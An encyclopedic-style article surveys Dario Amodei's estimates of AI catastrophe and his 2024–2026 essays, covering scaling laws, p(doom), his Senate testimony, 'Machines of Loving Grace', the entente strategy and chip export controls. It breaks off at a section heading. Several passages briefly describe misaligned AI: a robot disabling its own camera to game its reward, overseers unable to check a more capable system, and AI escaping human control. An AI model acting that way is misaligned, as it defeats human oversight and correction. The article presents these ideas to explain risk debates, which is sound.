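# Dario Amodei's Estimates of AI Catastrophe and His Essays on Risk, 2024–2026

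## Dario Amodei, Anthropic and the debate over AI risk before October 2024

Dario Amodei (born 1983) is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He is one of the best-known people in the industry to say that AI could end in disaster. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Between October 2024 and November 2026 he published a series of essays on what AI could do for people, how it could go wrong, and how the United States should handle its contest with China. The estimate and the essays draw on ideas that he and his colleagues had been developing for about a decade.

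### From biophysics to Anthropic

Before working on AI, Amodei earned a physics degree at Stanford in 2006 and a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton in 2011. His thesis was on measuring the collective behaviour of neural circuits. He then studied cancer cells at Stanford's medical school. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese technology company Baidu, and a year later he moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

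At Google he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper about accidental harm from machine-learning systems whose designers gave them the wrong objective or trained them badly. Its running example is a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own camera. The paper set out five such problems and treated them as ordinary research questions, at a time when most talk of dangerous AI concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines.

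Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, led a safety team there and became vice president of research. He worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He and his sister Daniela fell out with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and left in 2020 with nine other employees. In a remark transcribed in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Amodei described the work at OpenAI as a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and said the group came to want an organisation devoted to that bet "top to bottom".

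The group started Anthropic in January 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its founders thought that serious safety research required access to the largest models, so they would have to build them. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and perhaps merge the two companies. He declined both.

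### Scaling laws, and why developers say they "grow" models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is built around a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word fragment, or token, that might come next. Developers train the network by running it on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the true next token gets a higher probability. Researchers measure the remaining error as the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true next token, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

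The bet on scale rests on a regularity in that number. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Amodei guided the project, and three of the other researchers on it, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, later founded Anthropic with him. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the computation grows, so long as the other two don't become a bottleneck. For a developer who picks the best model size for each budget, the law for computation is

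L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computation that goes into training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent is small. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much. But some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the network's depth and width hardly mattered, so a company could estimate in advance how far a larger training run would lower the loss. Partly on the strength of these results, as Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts, the same group led the effort to train GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than the biggest model in the study.

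The law covers only average prediction error. It does not predict when a model will start to write working software or explain how to culture a pathogen, and Anthropic itself warned that large models differ in kind from small ones, with sudden changes that researchers fail to predict. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten at some point, since loss cannot fall to zero, but it has not flattened yet. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

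Because models are made this way, developers say they grow them. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but they don't write the steps by which the finished model translates a sentence or declines a request. Those steps form during training, spread over billions of numbers. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared the process to gardening, where the gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. His co-founder Chris Olah (2026) said that we understand an airplane, by contrast, because people designed every part of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large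 body of text.

This makes harmful behavior harder to trace in a model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can look for the lines of code responsible. A developer who suspects a model of such behavior has to test it from outside or learn to work out what the network is doing internally, which is the subject of a young field called interpretability.

### Misalignment, misuse and p(doom)

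Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. The cleaning robot that disables its camera is a harmless case. Anthropic used chess to explain why the problem might get worse as systems become more capable. A novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Similarly, people supervising a system more competent than themselves might be unable to tell whether it was doing what they wanted. Autonomy risk, or loss of control, is the danger that a misaligned system will act against people and they will be unable to stop it.

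Misuse is harm that people do with an obedient system. The user might be a lone attacker who wants help with a virus or a government that wants to watch its whole population. Misuse needs a different remedy from the danger that a model will pursue its own goals. Perfect obedience would remove that danger but would not reduce misuse, because the model would also obey people who want to do harm. Keeping criminals away from a model does nothing about the model's own goals.

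People who warn of "catastrophe" also have different outcomes in mind. The worst is human extinction. Another is a lasting loss of human control, in which people survive but can no longer correct or shut down the systems that decide what happens to them. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help might kill millions and still be a lesser catastrophe than either, because the survivors could recover and choose their own future.

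The half-joking term p(doom) refers to a person's stated probability that AI leads to disaster, but it doesn't specify which kind of disaster. A hypothetical forecaster might give 2% to extinction, 8% to a lasting loss of control without extinction, and 15% to a lesser catastrophe without either. Her p(doom) could be 2%, 10% or 25%, depending on which outcomes she counts. It also depends on the time span and on whether she assumes that very powerful AI gets built. Amodei's figure in 2023 was between 10% and 25%.

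Anthropic's official account that year gave no numerical estimate of the risk but described three possible scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods mostly work. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than its makers, and the right course is not to build it. Anthropic did not say which scenario was most likely. It said that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and that in a nearly pessimistic scenario its role might include helping to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

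### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and for some months afterwards the risk of catastrophe was front-page news. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause.

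Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

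The sentence contains no request to stop doing anything, which must have made it easier for chief executives to sign than the pause letter. It also gives no probability of extinction. Someone could honestly sign it whether they thought extinction was a 1% risk or likely, so Amodei's signature shows only that he took the possibility seriously.

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked for years on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) briefly explains why he was building a technology he feared, then turns to the speed of progress. He wrote that a system's power depends roughly on three quantities multiplied together: the number of chips that train it, which was growing two- to fivefold a year;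 the speed of each chip, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubled every year. Together, these rates imply roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. He urged the senators to write policy for the models of two or three years ahead.

Amodei grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present, while systems that might threaten humanity as a whole were a long-term danger. He wanted the senators to focus on large-scale misuse, above all in biology, which he placed two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the ones that can't be found in textbooks or through web searches. Models at the time could supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating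 two or three years ahead, Amodei argued that there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them.

Amodei's argument depended mostly on that extrapolation, because the finding itself was only of early signs. He described the study in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. The secrecy was understandable given the subject, but it left the public with no way to check his claims.

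Amodei was more guarded about extinction than his signature two months earlier might suggest. He wrote that the long-term risks could sound like science fiction but that he believed them "at least potentially real", and he thought policymakers might do best to approach them indirectly, by practising on the nearer ones. When the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked about countermeasures, Amodei estimated that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not much more.

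Amodei's recommendations went beyond voluntary promises. He wanted the government to secure the supply chain for advanced chips, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to pay for research on how to test them, since the methods were so immature. The tests might include checking whether a model could escape control. He wrote that because AI systems were so hard to control, strict standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped companies would instead race to meet the standards. He also argued that a secure chip supply chain would give the United States "breathing room" to regulate its own companies without giving up its lead. Critics would later call his support for caution at home and dominance abroad contradictory, but in these six pages from 2023 he presented dominance as a way to make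 caution possible.

Others at the hearing differed from Amodei. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio guessed that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100, though he showed no calculation. Russell wanted mathematical guarantees of the kind that nuclear engineers aim for, and said of language models that "we don't even know what their objectives are". Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and wanted a new regulatory agency, but he said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

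### Washington turns to competition

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked that afternoon what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips and called for "strategic decoupling". Russell, who had just visited Chinese laboratories, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from China, since most of the systems he saw there were inferior copies of American ones.

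Concerns about AI safety influenced federal policy for a while anyway. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Congress passed no general AI safety law to back it up. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

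The public had not lost interest to the same degree as lawmakers, who were now mostly interested in growth, chips and China. A September 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. By the Future of Life Institute's count, it has drawn 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

Amodei could have kept mostly to those subjects, since he had wanted to keep advanced chips from America's adversaries since at least 2023 and his company was selling to the businesses and agencies that the new policy favoured. Yet he kept returning to catastrophe, at greater length than before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives part of his reason. It reported that he was optimistic about the outcome, but only if AI leaders and governments were candid with people and took the threats more seriously.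 Whether that is reason enough for a chief executive to keep warning the public about his own product depends a good deal on what he said would happen and how likely he thought it was.

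## October 2024: "Machines of Loving Grace" and the case for AI's benefits

The first of Amodei's essays, "Machines of Loving Grace," was about what could go right with AI. He published it on his website in October 2024, taking the title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which computers look after people and free them to return to nature. He opened by denying that he was a pessimist. He wrote that he worked on risks largely because they were the only obstacle to a very good future, and he thought most people underestimated both how good that future could be and how bad the risks were.

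Amodei gave four reasons for having said so little about AI's benefits before. He thought market forces would deliver most of them whatever he said, while effort could still change the risks. He worried about sounding like a propagandist, because a company that dwells on its product's benefits seems to be distracting people from the harms. He disliked grandiosity, especially in AI leaders who talked like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought the science-fiction tone of much writing about the far future, with its uploaded minds and space travel, led people to take the substance less seriously.

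All of these reasons still held in October 2024, and the worry about propaganda fully applied to a chief executive writing at length about the good his product could do. Amodei went ahead because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed something to hope for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risk, he recalled that both enthusiasts for faster AI and safety advocates had oddly failed to offer anything inspiring to fight for.

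### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei avoided the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he found imprecise and loaded with hype. He wrote of "powerful AI" and defined it by six properties:

1. It is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
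2. It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, such as text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, more skilfully than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a job lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use.
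5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold it back. Amodei took the number of copies from the size of computing clusters that he expected by about 2027.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

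Amodei summarized his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is demanding because a system has to meet all six conditions at once. A model that proves famous theorems but goes off course when left alone for a week doesn't meet it.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejected both the view that such a country would improve itself and transform the world within days and the view that physical and social obstacles would leave it adding very little. He instead borrowed a method from economists, who ask how much output rises when a producer adds one more unit of labour, land or capital and holds the rest fixed. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking, for each task, how much more intelligence helps and what else is in short supply once intelligence is plentiful.

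Amodei listed five factors that would limit even a very intelligent AI. Physical processes such as cell division and the cooling of metals take time, and intelligence does not speed them up. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but need bigger accelerators to test them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly more intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change would constrain any AI that respected them. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

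Amodei expected most of these limits except the last to loosen with time. An intelligent system that lacks data can help build the instrument that collects it, and one slowed by animal experiments may find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. So he expected progress to be badly bottlenecked at first, then speed up as the system worked around its obstacles. The framework is useful for sorting arguments, but he also needed evidence about particular fields to produce a numerical estimate. He began with the field he had trained in.

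### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei asked readers to imagine AI as a virtual biologist. It would choose the questions, invent the methods and run the experiments, either through laboratory robots or by directing human staff as a professor directs graduate students. Many biologists expect more modest gains because they think of AI as a tool for analysing data, and biological data are often poor.

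He then argued that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries that give researchers a broad new power to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He estimated that researchers make about one a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He believed that a shortage of talent and creativity limited their number. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took some 25 years to see that it could edit genes. A number of the discoveries began as small projects that few people thought promising. He expected millions of excellent researchers to make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more.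 He reasoned that the rest of medicine mostly follows from them, so biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei predicted less than a hundredfold gain because experiments often have to be run in sequence. A million copies of an AI model can run many experiments at once, but they have to wait for a result when they need it to design the next experiment.

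Within those 5 to 10 years, Amodei hoped for the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most genetic disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's and a fall of 95% or more in cancer. He tended to present such hopes as continuing existing trends. Cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year, which compounds to a fall of 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100, most of the reduction he hoped for. He also wrote that another doubling of life expectancy, to 150, would be "on trend", because it had risen from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. This argument is weaker, since the earlier gain came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledged the difference but still used the trend to support his case.

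The earliest detailed reply from biology was McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, published that November by Asimov Press. McCarty shared Amodei's hopes but thought he had passed too quickly over the tools that laboratories would need first. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and a biologist who moves a plant gene into it can learn only by experiment whether the protein will work. McCarty also repeated a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques' laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film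 that nobody had told it to look for.

All of this fits under Amodei's own headings of speed, data and complexity, so the disagreement is about how fast intelligence can get around those limits. Some of McCarty's examples support Amodei's view. A salt-marsh bacterium doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs, and one non-profit hopes to map a mouse's brain for under $100 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 billion. These are the kind of broad tools that Amodei expected AI to produce in quantity. But a tenfold acceleration is hard to achieve. If even 30% of the time a line of research takes can't be shortened, the research can go only about three times faster, however quick the other steps become.

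Clinical trials are the most obvious such step. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three phases of cancer trials take 10.8 years on average, with less than a 5% chance of success in all three. At that pace, a drug that entered trials the day powerful AI arrived would still be in them at the end of Amodei's ten years. He answered that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. When something works very well, approval can be quick, as it was for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

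That is a fair answer if AI finds much better drugs, but there is little sign of that yet. According to the same review, molecules discovered with AI pass phase I, which mainly tests safety, almost 90% of the time, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients, they succeed about 40% of the time, the same as other drugs. This is only weak evidence about Amodei's forecast, because it comes from a few dozen molecules that people found with far weaker systems than he forecasts. But it does show that a better molecule for a known target isn't the same as the better understanding of disease that his answer requires.

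### Minds, poverty and work

Amodei expected neuroscience to advance at the same accelerated pace and to cure or prevent most mental illness, including depression, addiction and schizophrenia. He thought AI research would help directly, because a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in artificial networks was later found in the brains of mice.

Amodei was less sure about poverty. Income per person was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, against about $75,000 in the United States, and he doubted that intelligence could overcome corruption and the complexity of an economy as readily as it could invent a drug. He still hoped that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, poor countries would be healthier than rich ones are today. He also described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grew 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions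 made with AI's help, since several East Asian countries had managed 10% a year with human planners, and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. That is right only at the long end of the range, because growth of 20% a year multiplies income by about six in ten years, which takes $2,000 to roughly $12,400, but by only two and a half in five. Population growth would lower both figures.

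Economists have since worked out how hard such growth is to achieve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. In a simple version,

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below one, the scarcest task limits everything, a property economists call weak links. Suppose there are ten equal tasks and σ is one half. If machines make five of the tasks infinitely productive, total output merely doubles. To raise it tenfold they have to take over nine.

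When Jones and Tonetti calibrate their full model to the history of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call the results preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they describe as heroic.

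Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, added that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers sooner. Sabotaging one link can break a chain, so an AI system that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it raised incomes much. This argument complicates the essay's case for AI's benefits, but it fits Amodei's reasons for usually writing about risks.

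The economists' case rests on doubt that machines will soon take over the last tasks. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones accepts very rapid gains in AI but still expects only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. Other economists disagree. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

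Amodei's definition assumes something close to that speed for all work that a person can do at a computer, so a forecast based on the past 70 years partly assumes that he is wrong. Poor countries can also grow by adopting what rich ones already have, but only where roads, courts and habits allow it. McCarty gives the example of a flood-resistant rice that some farmers in India, Bangladesh and Nepal could not get because neighbours refused to trade with people of certain castes or communities. Amodei himself had listed such human constraints, and they are a good reason to treat his "dream" as a hope rather than a forecast.

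Amodei found the questions of work and meaning harder still. He thought people could find purpose in things that a machine does better, as they already do in games they will never win. He was much less certain how they would earn a living. He expected people to stay valuable for a time by doing the parts of each job that AI could not. In the long run, he thought the current economic system would stop making sense, and he did not claim to know what should replace it.

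### The entente strategy

Amodei made no optimistic forecast about peace and government. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would naturally favour democracy, since it helps whoever uses it, and better surveillance and propaganda are especially useful to autocrats. He thought people would have to fight for that outcome. His best guess at how to do so was an "entente strategy", a name he took from the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a policy research institute.

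A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, expand its AI capacity quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, giving it a clear, if temporary, lead in powerful AI. The coalition would turn that lead into military superiority while sharing AI's benefits with any country that supported its democratic aims. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until accepting the same bargain was better for them than competing with a stronger opponent. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

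Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in "The Hopium Wars", a post on the forum LessWrong. He called the entente a delusion and argued that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He said researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose control no matter which got there first. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards at home, out of self-interest, and to pursue what he called tool AI, systems that people can control and use for specific purposes.

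Amodei does not answer this directly in the essay. He had set the risks aside to describe a world that had overcome them, and in his account of the entente the danger comes from autocracies, not from AI itself. He wanted the coalition to scale up quickly but did not explain how it would learn to control what it built in the time available. One possible reply, implicit in the idea of a lead, is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and take care. He had hinted at this in his 2023 Senate testimony and argued it explicitly in 2026, but he does not make the argument here.

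The essay contains a reply to the proposal for tool AI. In it, the tenfold acceleration in biology comes from a virtual biologist that decides for itself what to investigate, not from a tool for analysing data. If Amodei was right, a world that kept to tools would get cures more slowly, and people would die in the meantime. How much that should count depends on how likely a loss of control is. "Suicide race" is a fair description only if the likelihood is very high. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%, which makes racing a gamble, and a reckless one if the two countries could agree to hold back.

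Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argued that a rival who saw the United States pulling ahead would then have good reason to attack its datacentres before the project was finished. Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow reason to expect such an advantage. A technology able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be catastrophic for its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they would hold more power at home than a democracy could easily check.

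Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer mutual restraint and race only because each fears that the other will. A reliable way to verify restraint could therefore stop them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. This depends on both governments believing in the danger, because leaders who think a loss of control is unlikely will still think winning is worth the race. Amodei's offer of shared benefits gives a rival some reason not to attack, but only if the rival trusts the coalition to keep its word after it has won.

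The entente also assumes that its opponent is racing. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warned that if the United States rushed to build it, China might be provoked to try.

### "As early as 2026"

In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic later made firmer predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that they would be built "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited the essay, although Amodei had given 2026 only as the earliest plausible date.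 In January 2026 Amodei was again more careful, writing that powerful AI might be one to two years away or considerably further.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, public models meet some parts of his definition and clearly miss others. They can prove unsolved theorems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it filled more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain the language, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person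 and a model found it together, but it easily passes the test Amodei set for mathematics.

AI still appears to fall short of working alone for weeks. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In January, Amodei cited a figure of about four hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were still improving quickly in November. A year of doubling at that pace would turn four hours into 32, or four working days, but models would still fail half of the tasks of that length, a rate few employers would accept from a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam,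 2026) compared extrapolations from such tests with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the length in OpenAI's records and 41 times the length in Google's.

Models are also weaker at tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Amodei's virtual biologist would need similar judgement every day to choose which questions to pursue.

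Powerful AI as Amodei defined it has not publicly arrived. He said only that it could come as early as 2026, which almost no outcome could refute. Anthropic's firmer wording is easier to test and will prove wrong unless a great deal changes in the next few months. Still, progress has not stalled, which makes 2026 a much better guess at the earliest date than it would otherwise have been, and some forecasters have moved towards his view. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that 2027 would probably bring an AI system good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had put even odds on that happening before 2029. Amodei's definition is more demanding, because it requires mastery of most fields rather than one. His forecast for biology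 covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so the trial results and growth figures from 2026 cannot yet show whether he was right.

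## 2025: Chip export controls and the contest with China

Three months after "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei drew on its idea of a coalition of democracies to advise the incoming president, Donald Trump. He and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and a well-known critic of Beijing, wrote "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", an op-ed published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025. They expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most sciences by about 2027. They urged Trump to keep and tighten the export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. Heads of Chinese AI companies had complained that a shortage of chips was their main obstacle, and Amodei and Pottinger took this as a sign that the controls worked.

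*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper, treats October 2022 as the turning point in the controls. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular Chinese firms, while the new rules targeted the computing power that all the most capable AI depends on. The op-ed defended this policy mainly as a way to keep a national advantage, an argument that did not depend on AI being dangerous.

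### What DeepSeek's costs showed

On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported spending under $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and many investors concluded that AI no longer needed so many expensive chips. A week later, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and the export controls also looked like a failure.

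Amodei replied on 29 January with an essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", arguing that DeepSeek's costs were about what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year as researchers find better methods. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his point of comparison, roughly a year earlier, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much by the time of V3. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he guessed was worth another factor of two. Together, these would make a model about eight times cheaper with no special breakthrough, roughly what DeepSeek had reported. He concluded that DeepSeek had come near the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, but that the savings were nowhere near what people were claiming.

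The calculation is less exact than it looks, because the factor of two was a guess and outsiders could not check what Sonnet had cost. The reported figure also covered only the training of one model. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that March, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said DeepSeek had spent billions on research and other work around the model, as American companies had. He was worried, though, that DeepSeek could now produce the engineering innovations behind frontier models, which only a handful of companies, all American, had been able to do before.

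Amodei's case for controls rests on the observation that when a given model becomes cheaper to build, companies spend more and build a better one. He told the Council that spending was growing about tenfold a year even as the cost of any fixed level of capability fell fourfold. If a billion dollars' worth of chips can now produce a much smarter model than before, it matters more who has that many chips.

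### A "unipolar" or a "bipolar" world

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China also got millions of them, there would be a "bipolar world" with a country of geniuses on each side. He did not think the balance would last. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes him as writing that China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything.

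Amodei wrote that if China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies owning such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He explained in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only to prevent it from gaining military dominance. He called the controls "existentially important", but the danger he meant in these passages was a shift in world power, and he said little about AI escaping anyone's control.

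404 Media objected that the United States was militarising AI as well. OpenAI had partnered with the weapons company Anduril, and other American technology companies were competing for Pentagon contracts. The outlet asked why people should have to choose between two all-powerful AIs when they could decide not to weaponise the technology.

Amodei's answer, so far as he had one in 2025, was that he doubted Beijing and Washington could agree to hold back. He told the Council that he supported talks but was "not especially optimistic", because the two sides were racing for something with perhaps more economic and military value than everything else put together. He made an exception for the danger of AI acting on its own against human interests, which he thought might threaten all of humanity. There he could imagine limited measures like those on nuclear safety, and more cooperation if strong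 evidence showed that the danger was imminent. (In 2026 he would propose coordination with China himself.)

### The buffer argument

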